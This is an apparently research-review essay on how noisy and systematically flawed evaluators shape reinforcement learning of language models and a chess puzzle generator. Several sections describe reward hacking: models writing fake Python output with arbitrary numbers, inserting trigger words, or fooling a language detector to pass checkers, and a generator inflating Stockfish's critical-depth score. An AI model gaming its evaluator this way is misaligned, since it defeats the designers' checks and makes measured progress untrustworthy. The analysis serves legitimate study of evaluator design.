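A KL penalty changes the end point of training. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty, the share of bad responses settles where the push from the reward balances the pull of the reference model. When the push is weaker, that share settles at a higher level. If the reference model is wrong half the time and the penalty's coefficient in their equation is a tenth of the learning rate, the share settles at about 7% with a perfect evaluator and 14% with the evaluator from the worked example, however long training continues. When J is negative, the penalty stops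 the share of bad responses from rising all the way to 100%.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) proposes a correction for noisy rewards and also reports runs without it. Gupta and Joshi put the losses from independent random flips in these uncorrected runs at between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. The training used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, so it failed to meet two of the conditions for a common end point. It also had no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short additional test raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so the training setup may account for part of the largest losses.

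### When the model seldom finds a right answer

The equation also implies that a model never improves if all its responses are bad, because p is then 1 and the right-hand side is zero. However good the evaluator is, reinforcement learning can only strengthen a right answer that the model sometimes writes. A weak model starts with p close to 1, and noise seems to affect weak models differently.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained several models on 57,000 mathematics problems. They used PPO, the older method in which a second network predicts the expected reward, with four responses per problem and no KL penalty. For a randomly chosen share of the problems, they reversed the rewards of all four responses, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. They then tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

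Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5% accuracy and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards. With rewards flipped for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), it still reached 72.02%, and most of this improvement came within 150 steps. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40% flips, although it learned more slowly. But the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero with 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slow improvement.

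Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning. That fits the requirement that the model already produce some right answers, but it doesn't explain why Llama got worse rather than staying the same. One possible reason is that the equation describes only the average update, while updates in a real run vary around that average. When a model gets all four responses wrong and the rewards are reversed, each response earns 1. The second network had predicted a much lower reward, so PPO makes all four wrong responses more likely. When the rewards aren't reversed, PPO makes four wrong responses less likely. These updates should roughly cancel over many questions, but a model that is usually wrong receives many of them, and a run cannot recover once the model stops producing right answers. GRPO would ignore such groups. The experiments don't isolate the cause, so this explanation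 remains a guess.

Training Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed at a 50% flip rate, where J is 0 and the equation predicts no change. A particular run can thus still go wrong when the evaluator is right on average, especially if a single random event reverses several rewards at once.

### When errors come in groups

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they considered flips of single responses too mild to count as real noise. They thought such flips make the reward sparser and slow training but have little effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of noise and found signs of the opposite.

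The models trained on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three unit tests, and their reward was the share of tests passed. The flip rate was 10%, and the experiments varied which verdicts flipped together. The table gives the average reward on 90 other problems at the last evaluation, scored without flips.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
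| All tests, for every response in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every response in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one response | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Reversing the rewards for an entire group caused no measurable loss, while separate flips for individual responses lowered scores by 2 to 5 points. Several of these figures come from one or two runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but both models did worse with separate flips.

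The way GRPO computes advantages suggests why. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − f)A − fA, or (1 − 2f)A, which keeps the right sign as long as f is below one half. At a rate of 10%, one group in ten has its advantages reversed and the rest are correct. If each reward is instead reversed independently at the same rate, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one error. When all eight responses are wrong, a full reversal produces no update because their rewards are still equal, but independent errors often produce a full-sized update towards whichever wrong response happened to pass.

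Evaluators with the same error rates can produce different updates even when all the errors are shared within a group. Plesner and colleagues also considered an evaluator that makes two separate random decisions for each group, one about rejecting all the right responses and one about passing all the wrong ones. If each happens 30% of the time, the group's comparisons are unchanged 49% of the time, reversed 9% of the time and lost in the remaining 42%, because every response then earns the same reward. An evaluator that instead reverses every reward in a group 30% of the time would preserve the comparisons in the other 70%. Both evaluators have a J of 0.4 and the same average advantage, but the updates vary half as much with the first. Swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates makes no difference with the first evaluator, unlike in Rad and colleagues' experiment, where the errors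 were independent.

Plesner and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with full reversals on Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training. Clean training raised this to 0.890, averaged over two late evaluations. The noisy runs stayed within 1 point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20%, and were 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. These estimates are imprecise because the 95% confidence intervals are wide. At 20%, the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40%, where J is 0.2. The model trained at that rate solved 75.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.4% for the clean model. It matched the clean model on the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts, so it could still find the right programs, but less consistently.

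A fixed penalty of 0.25 for leaving out the code block makes these results look somewhat better than they should. The noise never flipped this penalty, so the model learned to include the code block even when the test verdicts were random. Early responses often failed to finish within the length limit, and the records don't show how much of the improvement came from better formatting and how much from better programming.

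In a smaller check on graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B improved from 54.0% to a best score of 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with 30% of the groups reversed. Each figure comes from a single run, and the training algorithm was different, so the check suggests only that the tolerance isn't limited to code.

The most important limitation for search-based evaluators is that Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a prompt came up, so a mistake in one pass through the data would usually be absent in the next. A chess engine tends to repeat its mistakes, so they cannot average out over repeated visits to the same position. They can only cancel across positions, if the engine overrates about as many bad moves as it underrates. If the errors follow a pattern in the responses, the model may learn to trigger them, even when J is favourable.

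### Small errors in graded scores

Youden's index describes pass-or-fail verdicts. A graded evaluator returns an estimate, such as a winning chance, and the harm from a small error in that estimate depends on how much the responses in the group actually differ. GRPO can turn a difference of one percentage point into a full-sized update, as in the earlier example of four nearly equal chess moves.

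Suppose an engine's estimates of winning chances have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. In a group where the true winning chances have a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured advantages have a 0.99 correlation with the true ones. If the true standard deviation is 1 point, the correlation drops to about 0.32, and only a tenth of the variation in the advantages reflects real differences between the moves. GRPO scales the advantages in both groups to the same overall size, so the noisy group changes the model as much as the informative one.

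Rollouts can produce much larger fluctuations. If four reasoning steps each lead to the right answer half the time, and the evaluator runs eight rollouts from each, the rollouts might succeed 5, 4, 4 and 3 times, for scores of 0.625, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.375. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, although the steps are equally good. Such differences are common because the standard deviation of each score is about 0.18. Halving that standard deviation would take four times as many rollouts.

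A pass-or-fail evaluator that gave these four steps the same verdict would produce no update. One advantage of graded rewards is that they produce updates for most such groups, but some of those updates are pure noise. The direct loss from preferring one of two equal moves is small, because the true reward hardly changes. The indirect effects may matter more, since the model also becomes more likely to repeat whatever reasoning came before the move that scored higher by chance, and the noisy updates dilute the useful ones.

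An evaluator that always returns the same score for the same move has a slightly different effect. If the network that imitates Stockfish rates one of two equal moves 0.51 and the other 0.50, it will do so every time, so repeated training could make the model almost always choose the first, reducing the variety of its moves without improving its play.

Without division by the standard deviation, small differences in reward stay small. Rad and colleagues note that the gap between good and bad pass-or-fail responses is then J instead of J/σ. J therefore still determines the direction of learning. The noise remains but no longer grows as the true differences shrink.

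Lv and colleagues found a related problem in reward models they trained to predict how helpful people would find a response. Less accurate models gave scores that bunched around 0.5. The variance of the scores was 0.194 for a model with 85% accuracy, 0.116 at 75% and 0.067 at 65%. A language model trained with the 75% reward model did nearly as well as one trained with the 85% model, and the latter had a net advantage of 4% in head-to-head comparisons. Training with the 65% model produced clearly worse results, though they could not separate the effect of its extra mistakes from that of its narrow range of scores. GRPO's division would widen the range again, but it would enlarge the mistakes by the same factor.

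### Random rewards that improved a model

A reward that ignores the response has a J of 0, so the model should learn nothing from it. But Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families. The Qwen result is also hard to reconcile with the other experiments at a J of 0, in which Rad and colleagues' model gained 0.6 points on code and Lv and colleagues' training collapsed. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for Qwen's improvement.

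*Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token cancel on average, but clipping can upset this balance when the trainer makes several updates from one batch. With the band of 0.8 to 1.2 from the earlier example, a token that started at a probability of 0.10 gets no more upward pushes once it passes 0.12, but it still gets downward ones. A token that started at 0.90 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, so clipping never removes its upward pushes, but it does remove the downward ones if the token falls below 0.72. Tokens that are already likely therefore get a net upward push, which makes the model's usual outputs more frequent.

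Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its reasoning without running it, and responses that did so were more often right. The share of such responses rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with uninformative rewards. When Shao, Li and colleagues removed clipping, or arranged the training so that it had no effect, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because they changed the suspected cause and observed the result. How clipping helps remains in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) also finds that clipping makes a model's output more predictable under random rewards, but that greater predictability alone is not enough to improve accuracy.

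Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest word for word more than half the time, while a Llama model seldom could. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards might therefore help the model recall memorised answers. This would explain why the effect depends so much on the model and the test, but not how random rewards improve recall. Clipping could be the mechanism, so the two explanations are compatible.

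A broader explanation is that the model already had the necessary skills and needed very little training to use them. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compares models that are more and less suited to their tasks and concludes that this fit, not just contamination, determines how well training withstands noisy rewards. Accurate rewards still gave the best results.

Lv and colleagues provide some of the evidence for this view. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "let me check", without checking its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, not far below the 75.85% reached with correct rewards. It later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the answer. The experiment shows that a reward can improve accuracy without containing any information about which answers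 are right. But a reward for particular phrases is not random, and the same model collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for half the questions. Existing skill therefore cannot fully explain gains from random rewards, and something in the training procedure must also favour the useful habits.

Models may also appear to tolerate wrong rewards partly because some labels assumed to be wrong are correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang (2026) that used a model's answers that had been marked wrong as incorrect labels. Of these, 16.4% were actually correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. A model trained entirely on incorrect labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean labels.

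These findings make it risky to judge a noisy evaluator by whether the model improved. A 20-point improvement could come from the evaluator, from clipping or from memorised problems. A designer can separate these causes by repeating the run with random rewards and testing both trained models on problems newer than their training data. Lv and colleagues' model scored 72.02%, compared with 5% for the untrained model, and this result would be easier to interpret with such a comparison.

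## Systematic errors that a model can learn to trigger

An evaluator's error is systematic if it depends on some property of the prompt or response, such as the kind of move a model proposes. Training can change how often that property appears, and so change the error rate. For example, if an engine accepts every losing move of a particular kind, the share of losing moves it accepts rises as the model plays more of that kind. The model could not raise that share by playing differently if the engine accepted one losing move in ten at random.

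Suppose a model finds a winning move 20% of the time, and two engines each pass all the winning moves and 10% of the losing ones. The first engine's mistakes are random. The second passes every unsound sacrifice, a kind that makes up 10% of the losing moves, and rejects all other losing moves. Both engines have a false-positive rate of 10% and a J (Youden's index) of 0.9, and both pass 28% of the model's moves. In a large GRPO group, they give these average advantages:

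| Kind of move | Engine with random errors | Engine that passes unsound sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Winning move | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Unsound sacrifice | −0.40 | 1.60 |
| Other losing move | −0.40 | −0.62 |

Training with the first engine discourages all losing moves equally, while training with the second encourages unsound sacrifices as strongly as winning moves. If training with the second engine removed all other losing moves and left winning moves and unsound sacrifices in their original ratio, 29% of the model's moves would be unsound sacrifices. The engine would pass all of them, so its false-positive rate would rise from 10% to 100% and J would fall to 0.

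Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the model as well as the evaluator. If an engine badly overrates a sacrifice that the model never proposes, for example, training cannot reinforce that sacrifice.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

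Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted known errors in an otherwise accurate checker, which compares answers and does no searching. The model had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate any number of these problems with exact answers, so the researchers could track both the true reward and the measured reward throughout training.

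They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new problems and four responses to each. In some runs, the checker made random errors. In others, it passed any response that contained a chosen word, or any answer close enough to the right one. It could also reject right answers depending on whether the response used the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed equation. The table gives the percentage of 500 new problems that each model solved on its first attempt after training.

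| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random: passes 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random: passes 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random: rejects 20% of right answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random: rejects 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use the LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
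| Rejects right answers that lack the LaTeX marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of these errors as a delay, although when the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training. The systematic false positives did much more harm, and the two trigger words had very different effects.

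When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the models began their responses with it and then worked through the problem, mostly correctly. When it rewarded "python", they wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number presented as the program's output. Training also reinforced the way of answering that came with each word, although the checker rewarded only the word itself.

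Once every response contains "Certainly", every response passes and the model stops improving. The same happens with "python", but by then the model has replaced its arithmetic with made-up output. At the start of training, only about a fifth of the models' answers were right, so a response containing "python" received roughly five times as much reward, on average, as one without it. This probably explains why responses with code could become common before the arithmetic improved.

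Qwen also learned less arithmetic than the "Certainly" result of 64.3% suggests. The untrained model already solved 53.3% of the problems when sampled at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. The "Certainly" model mainly lacked consistency, since it solved 90.0% of the problems when given 16 attempts at each, almost as many as the model trained without errors (91.0%).

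Passing nearly right answers also stopped the models' progress early. By about step 50, the checker was passing nearly every response. Making the tolerance ten times narrower improved the final results by only 2 to 4 points. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range to cover only answers above the right one or only those below it. This checker passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. The suggested reason is that a one-sided range keeps pushing the model to overestimate or underestimate.

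The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the rule involving that word had no effect on it. It also did worse than the other models when the checker accepted near misses. Its accuracy fell during training at every tolerance except the narrowest, 0.01%, where it levelled off.

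### Predicting which triggers take hold

To explain why some triggers do more damage, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, calculated from true rewards, of the responses that contain the trigger. It is positive if those responses are right more often than the model's other responses, and negative if less often.

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time. In a large group, a right response then has a true advantage of 2 and a wrong one has −0.5. Suppose also that the phrases "carry the digit" and "roughly speaking" each appear in 12% of the responses. If responses with "carry the digit" are right 30% of the time, the phrase's conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25. If responses with "roughly speaking" are right 10% of the time, that phrase's conditional advantage is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.25.

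Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the conditional advantage and the trigger's initial frequency, which is 0.03 for "carry the digit" and −0.03 for "roughly speaking". Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately. On their account, rewarding "carry the digit" should make accuracy level off too early, because the phrase tends to accompany sound working, while rewarding "roughly speaking" should make accuracy collapse. If "roughly speaking" appeared in only 1% of responses, the product would be −0.0025, and the phrase would probably disappear before it could do much harm.

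They tested this on OLMo with three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of its responses before training. They trained one model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about 30 with a negative one. These are four of the phrases they describe, with the products added:

| Phrase that earned a reward | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final true reward |
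|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Training without errors gives a final reward of about 0.9. Multiplying a phrase's frequency by its conditional advantage does not rank the damage well. The first two phrases did about the same damage, although the product for one is three times that for the other. The last two have almost the same conditional advantage, but the phrase that was twice as common destroyed nearly all the model's ability, while the other did no visible harm. The words "reason step by" come from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. It therefore seems better to consider the two factors separately. The sign of the conditional advantage indicates what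 kind of failure to expect, and the frequency matters most when the sign is negative. Each phrase had only one training run, and 18 of the runs hit a time limit before the planned 300 steps.

The result also depends on how reliably the trigger earns a reward. In another experiment, the checker passed wrong responses containing "python" only some of the time. When it passed 80% of them, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than with an accurate checker.

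At the 50% setting, the model can still gain by being right. This is a likelier explanation for the result than Gupta and Joshi's, which is that conditional advantage was too low, because conditional advantage is calculated from true rewards and doesn't depend on how often the checker makes the mistake. Among responses that contain "python", right answers always pass and wrong ones pass with probability 0.5, so J is 0.5. J falls to 0.2 at 80%, which would make learning slow, and to 0 at 100%. Also, if responses with fake code are always wrong, they earn 0.5 on average at the 50% setting, so ordinary responses earn more once over half of them are right.

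Some triggers are hard for a model to produce reliably. When the checker passed wrong responses whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and training was only delayed. The main exceptions were wide ranges and ranges near the length the model's responses reached anyway.

### False negatives that a model learns to avoid

Systematic false negatives reward a model for changing how it presents right answers. When the checker rejected right answers containing the LaTeX marker, both models stopped using the marker and finished within half a point of normal training. OLMo finished almost 9 points behind normal training when the checker required the marker instead.

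In a more extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every right answer that a language-detection program classified as English. At first, almost no response could earn a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and the false-negative rate fell quickly. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the program misidentify the language. Both models still improved at arithmetic, but more slowly. Neither solution would suit a designer who wanted readable English answers.

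A model can learn to avoid false negatives only if some of its correct answers pass. If an evaluator rejects every answer on a topic, the model has nothing to learn from, and Egashira and colleagues note that its progress on that topic will stall. False negatives from real checkers can also cause a lasting loss in performance. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics study in which a model scored 51.8 when trained with a rule-based checker and 54.5 when a second model recovered some of the correct answers that the checker had rejected.

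False negatives and false positives can also interact. Qwen's switch to Chinese protected it from the "Certainly" error because it no longer used the English word. OLMo's accuracy collapsed under the same combination of rules, although each rule alone had caused only a delay or an early plateau.

### Errors that apply to only one problem

For some systematic false positives, there is no trick a model can learn that works across problems. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Zhang trained pairs of models on 250 Python problems from MBPP. One model in each pair was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same. Zhang then scored both models on the larger set.

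In five pairs of 400-step training runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, the training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the larger set. On 292 other problems, the models trained on the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The false positives had inflated the training reward without a measurable loss of accuracy. But the models in both groups gained only 2 to 3 points from training, so the errors had little learning to disrupt.

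The same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, but the models showed no sign of learning to exploit this. False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and found no growth in the share of false positives. The evidence is fairly strong for the DeepSeek model, but the test on the Llama model had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

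When every passing program in a group is wrong, training reinforces only wrong programs. This happened in about 12% of the groups in which any program passed. On the problem with the largest persistent source of false positives, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, so the model had not settled on a single program that would pass. The models had also made most of the same mistakes before training. The weak tests therefore seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models a way to produce more.

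Wrong answer keys are also specific to each problem, but they do more harm because they reject the right answer as well as rewarding a wrong one. Zhu and Kang built such keys from wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given before training, and trained the same model on them (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). Averaged over several sets of competition problems, the loss of accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. Two of those sets were newer than the model, so memorised answers cannot fully explain the pattern.

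Gupta and Joshi place these keys among the errors that a model cannot exploit. That needs qualifying, because the model earned 149% more reward during training on the wrong keys than on correct ones. The wrong keys matched answers that the model already tended to give, and training made it more confident in those answers. It found no single trick that worked on every problem, but it was rewarded for repeating its own mistakes. When given several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower after training than before.

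Youden's index (J) ranks incorrect answer keys in the wrong order of harm. If every key is one of the model's own mistakes, right answers always fail and some wrong ones pass, so J is negative. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as keys, which almost every response fails, right or wrong, so J is close to 0. The random keys should therefore do less harm, but they left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its accuracy before training. With keys built from its own mistakes, the model scored 0 to 5.6 points below what it achieved with a reward only for putting the final answer in a box. One possible reason is that the model's mistakes usually come at the end of complete, properly formatted solutions, so rewarding them still reinforces some useful habits.

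Mistakes by human annotators also reduced model performance. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### Does the kind of error matter more than the rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow training, while exploitable false positives can stop progress or cause a collapse. Systematic errors that the model cannot exploit either reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. They also find exploitation outside experiments with planted errors. For instance, language-model judges sometimes approve empty or formulaic responses, and some models trained with such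 judges ended up writing little else.

The contrast between "Certainly" and "python" is good evidence for this view, as is the one-sided range that did more harm despite fewer initial errors. But the error rate still matters. When "python" earned an undeserved reward 50% of the time instead of 100%, the result was a slight delay rather than a collapse, and the damage from wrong answer keys grew with their number. The claim is most convincing for average error rates measured before training, which can be low even when one trigger always works.

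The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results came from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues, who studied deliberately simple errors.

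If researchers call an error exploitable only after a model has exploited it, the label can't explain why the model did so. Conditional advantage and initial frequency avoid this problem because researchers can measure both before training, although measuring conditional advantage requires true rewards. So far, researchers have tested these factors only on planted phrases in one arithmetic task.

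### Which search errors a model could exploit

None of these experiments used a chess engine or a proof search as the evaluator, so the classification below is an inference from how the errors arise.

| Source of the search error | Likely type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Too few rollouts from a reasoning step | Close to random | Each evaluation draws new samples |
| Scattered mistakes in an engine's estimates | Systematic, but probably hard to exploit | They recur in the same position but may share no feature that the model can reproduce elsewhere |
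| Losses beyond the engine's horizon | Exploitable | Moves that delay a loss can score well in many positions |
| Choosing the best of several noisy estimates | Possibly exploitable | Forcing moves can gain an advantage by leaving fewer good replies |
| Blind spots in a network that imitates an engine | Exploitable if they affect a recognisable kind of move | The network repeats the mistake and does not search for a refutation |
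| A completer that repairs unsound steps | Possibly exploitable | The model could learn to write steps that the completer finds easy to repair |
| A proof search that runs out of time | Systematic false negative | The model could avoid it by making claims that are easier to prove |
| A faulty translation into a formal statement | Exploitable if certain wording causes it | The same wording could make many false claims provable |
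| Too few unit tests | Usually specific to one problem | It becomes exploitable if one shortcut passes the tests for many problems |

In the experiments with rejected formats, a model could change its format or language without changing its answer. But in proof search, if long proofs time out, the easiest way to get more reward may be to avoid difficult claims. The evaluator would then report fewer failures, and each claim it accepted could be true, even as the model became less useful.

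Horizon errors are a more direct danger. By analogy with the arithmetic task, the most dangerous would be a losing sacrifice that the model already plays often, because it combines a high initial frequency with a negative conditional advantage. A designer could look for such moves before training by sampling the model's moves and checking the highly rated ones with a much deeper search. This check would miss moves that the model starts to play only during training.

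## Overfitting to a search procedure

The most detailed example of a model learning to exploit a chess search comes from puzzle generation. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a transformer to produce new positions and rewarded it when a Stockfish search suggested that a position would make a good puzzle. The transformer has 200 million parameters and a vocabulary of 31 symbols, and it can write only chess positions in standard notation. Although it is not a general language model, it also writes one symbol at a time, and its training method resembles GRPO.

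### How the engine scored a puzzle

The model first learned to imitate about 4.4 million puzzles from Lichess. Reinforcement learning then rewarded positions with a single solution that a player would be unlikely to expect.

To test for a single solution, Stockfish compared the winning chances of the best and second-best moves. The gap had to be at least 0.5, looser than the 0.7 Lichess uses for its own puzzles. If Stockfish found a forced mate within 15 moves, the test required that no other move force mate.

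Counter-intuitiveness is harder to define. Feng and colleagues treated a shallow search as a stand-in for a player's first impression and a deep search as a stand-in for the truth. Stockfish searches to depth one, then two, and so on, and its top move can change along the way. The critical depth is the depth at which it first picks its final move. If Stockfish ranks a pawn capture first through depth 17 and a quiet bishop retreat first from depth 18 onward, the critical depth is 18.

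The final score gave critical depth a weight of 0.8. It also subtracted any material the first move captured, with a weight of 0.1, because captures are seldom surprising. To choose these weights, the researchers picked 39 counter-intuitive positions and 45 ordinary ones by hand, then looked for the weights that best ranked the first group above the second. They measured the ranking by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and a little under 0.5 for a random one. The chosen score reached 0.73 on these 84 positions and 0.74 on another 41. The second result may be slightly too high, since they also used those 41 positions to choose between versions of the score.

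Critical depth alone did just as well, at 0.73 and 0.74, so the counter-intuitiveness score was close to a single number from one engine's search. It still ranked many ordinary positions above surprising ones. On about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score had a correlation of 0.34 with the puzzles' difficulty ratings and 0.02 with their popularity among players.

A position earned 1 if it passed both tests, 0 if it was legal but failed either one, and −2 if it was illegal.

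### What the model learned to exploit

Before reinforcement learning, 0.22% of the model's positions passed both tests. In the first runs, the researchers encouraged variety with a bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's output is. After several hundred steps, the average reward rose almost to 1, but nearly all the positions that passed were the same puzzle, repeated again and again. With more training, most of the model's positions became illegal.

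A larger bonus prevented the repetition but led the model to crowd the board with pieces, which made its output less predictable. The average reward never rose above zero.

Feng and colleagues then replaced the simple reward with one that a position could earn only if it also differed from earlier puzzles. Requiring a minimum entropy slowed the collapse but did not stop it. They next required each new board to differ from earlier successes by at least six edits, or roughly six changed pieces. This stabilized training for the first time, but the model learned to rearrange pieces irrelevant to the puzzle while keeping the same tactic and solution. The final version therefore also compared the first move of the solution, and with all the filters in place the model kept producing varied puzzles for 5,000 steps.

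A chess player can legally have two queens or three knights after promoting a pawn, but this rarely happens in real games. Over 30% of the generated puzzles came to have more pieces of some kind than a standard set, and the share was rising. These boards increased both the reward and the entropy. After the researchers added a separate rule that set the reward for such boards to zero, the share fell to about 5%.

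They also relied on a KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.01, the model could still drift into strange positions when the entropy bonus was high. Raising the coefficient to 0.03 largely prevented this. Mixing in puzzles from a set of 100,000 good Lichess examples kept the model even closer to realistic chess.

None of these measures dealt with an exploit that depends on the search itself. Some positions let the losing side give a string of pointless checks. Each check and its forced reply add two half-moves before the solution takes effect, so Stockfish probably has to search deeper to find that the solution works. This raises the critical depth without improving the puzzle. It resembles the horizon effect, in which delaying moves push a loss beyond the engine's search depth. Crowded boards seem to raise the critical depth in a similar way, since they give the engine more lines to examine.

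In this last case, Stockfish is right about the best move. The mistake is treating a slow search as a sign of a surprising idea, and a larger search budget would not correct it. Repetition was a different problem. The repeated puzzle may have deserved its reward the first time, but the original reward did not include an incentive for variety.

### How much of the gain was real

After reinforcement learning with the filters, 2.5% of the model's positions passed both tests, more than ten times the original share. The best model trained only to imitate Lichess puzzles reached 0.4%, and 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles themselves passed.

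The share of positions with a single solution stayed at around 20% throughout, so most of the gain came from the counter-intuitiveness score, the part most open to exploitation. Stockfish supplied both the training reward and the 2.5% figure, which is itself a measured reward. A measured reward can mean little by itself, since in the early runs the pass rate was nearly 100% when the model was writing the same puzzle over and over.

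The human ratings are better evidence. Eight strong players, with Lichess ratings between 2000 and 2400, scored 40 puzzles from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect) without knowing the order of the sources. Ten puzzles each came from chess books, Lichess, the trained model and a booklet the researchers had compiled. All 40 had passed the engine's tests, and each group had the same mix of themes, such as sacrifices and promotions to a lesser piece.

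| Source of the puzzles | Realism | Difficulty | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.74 | 2.60 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 2.53 | 2.41 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Trained model, selected by engine score | 2.28 | 2.59 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Booklet, selected with human help | 2.59 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

Players rated the model's puzzles above the Lichess puzzles on everything except realism. Both groups consisted of high-scoring positions from samples of a million, so the comparison is reasonably fair, and it suggests that the model had learned more than how to slow down Stockfish. The low realism score is consistent with the problem of surplus pieces. But the players did not rate any puzzles the model generated before reinforcement learning, so the study cannot show how much of the advantage came from the engine's reward.

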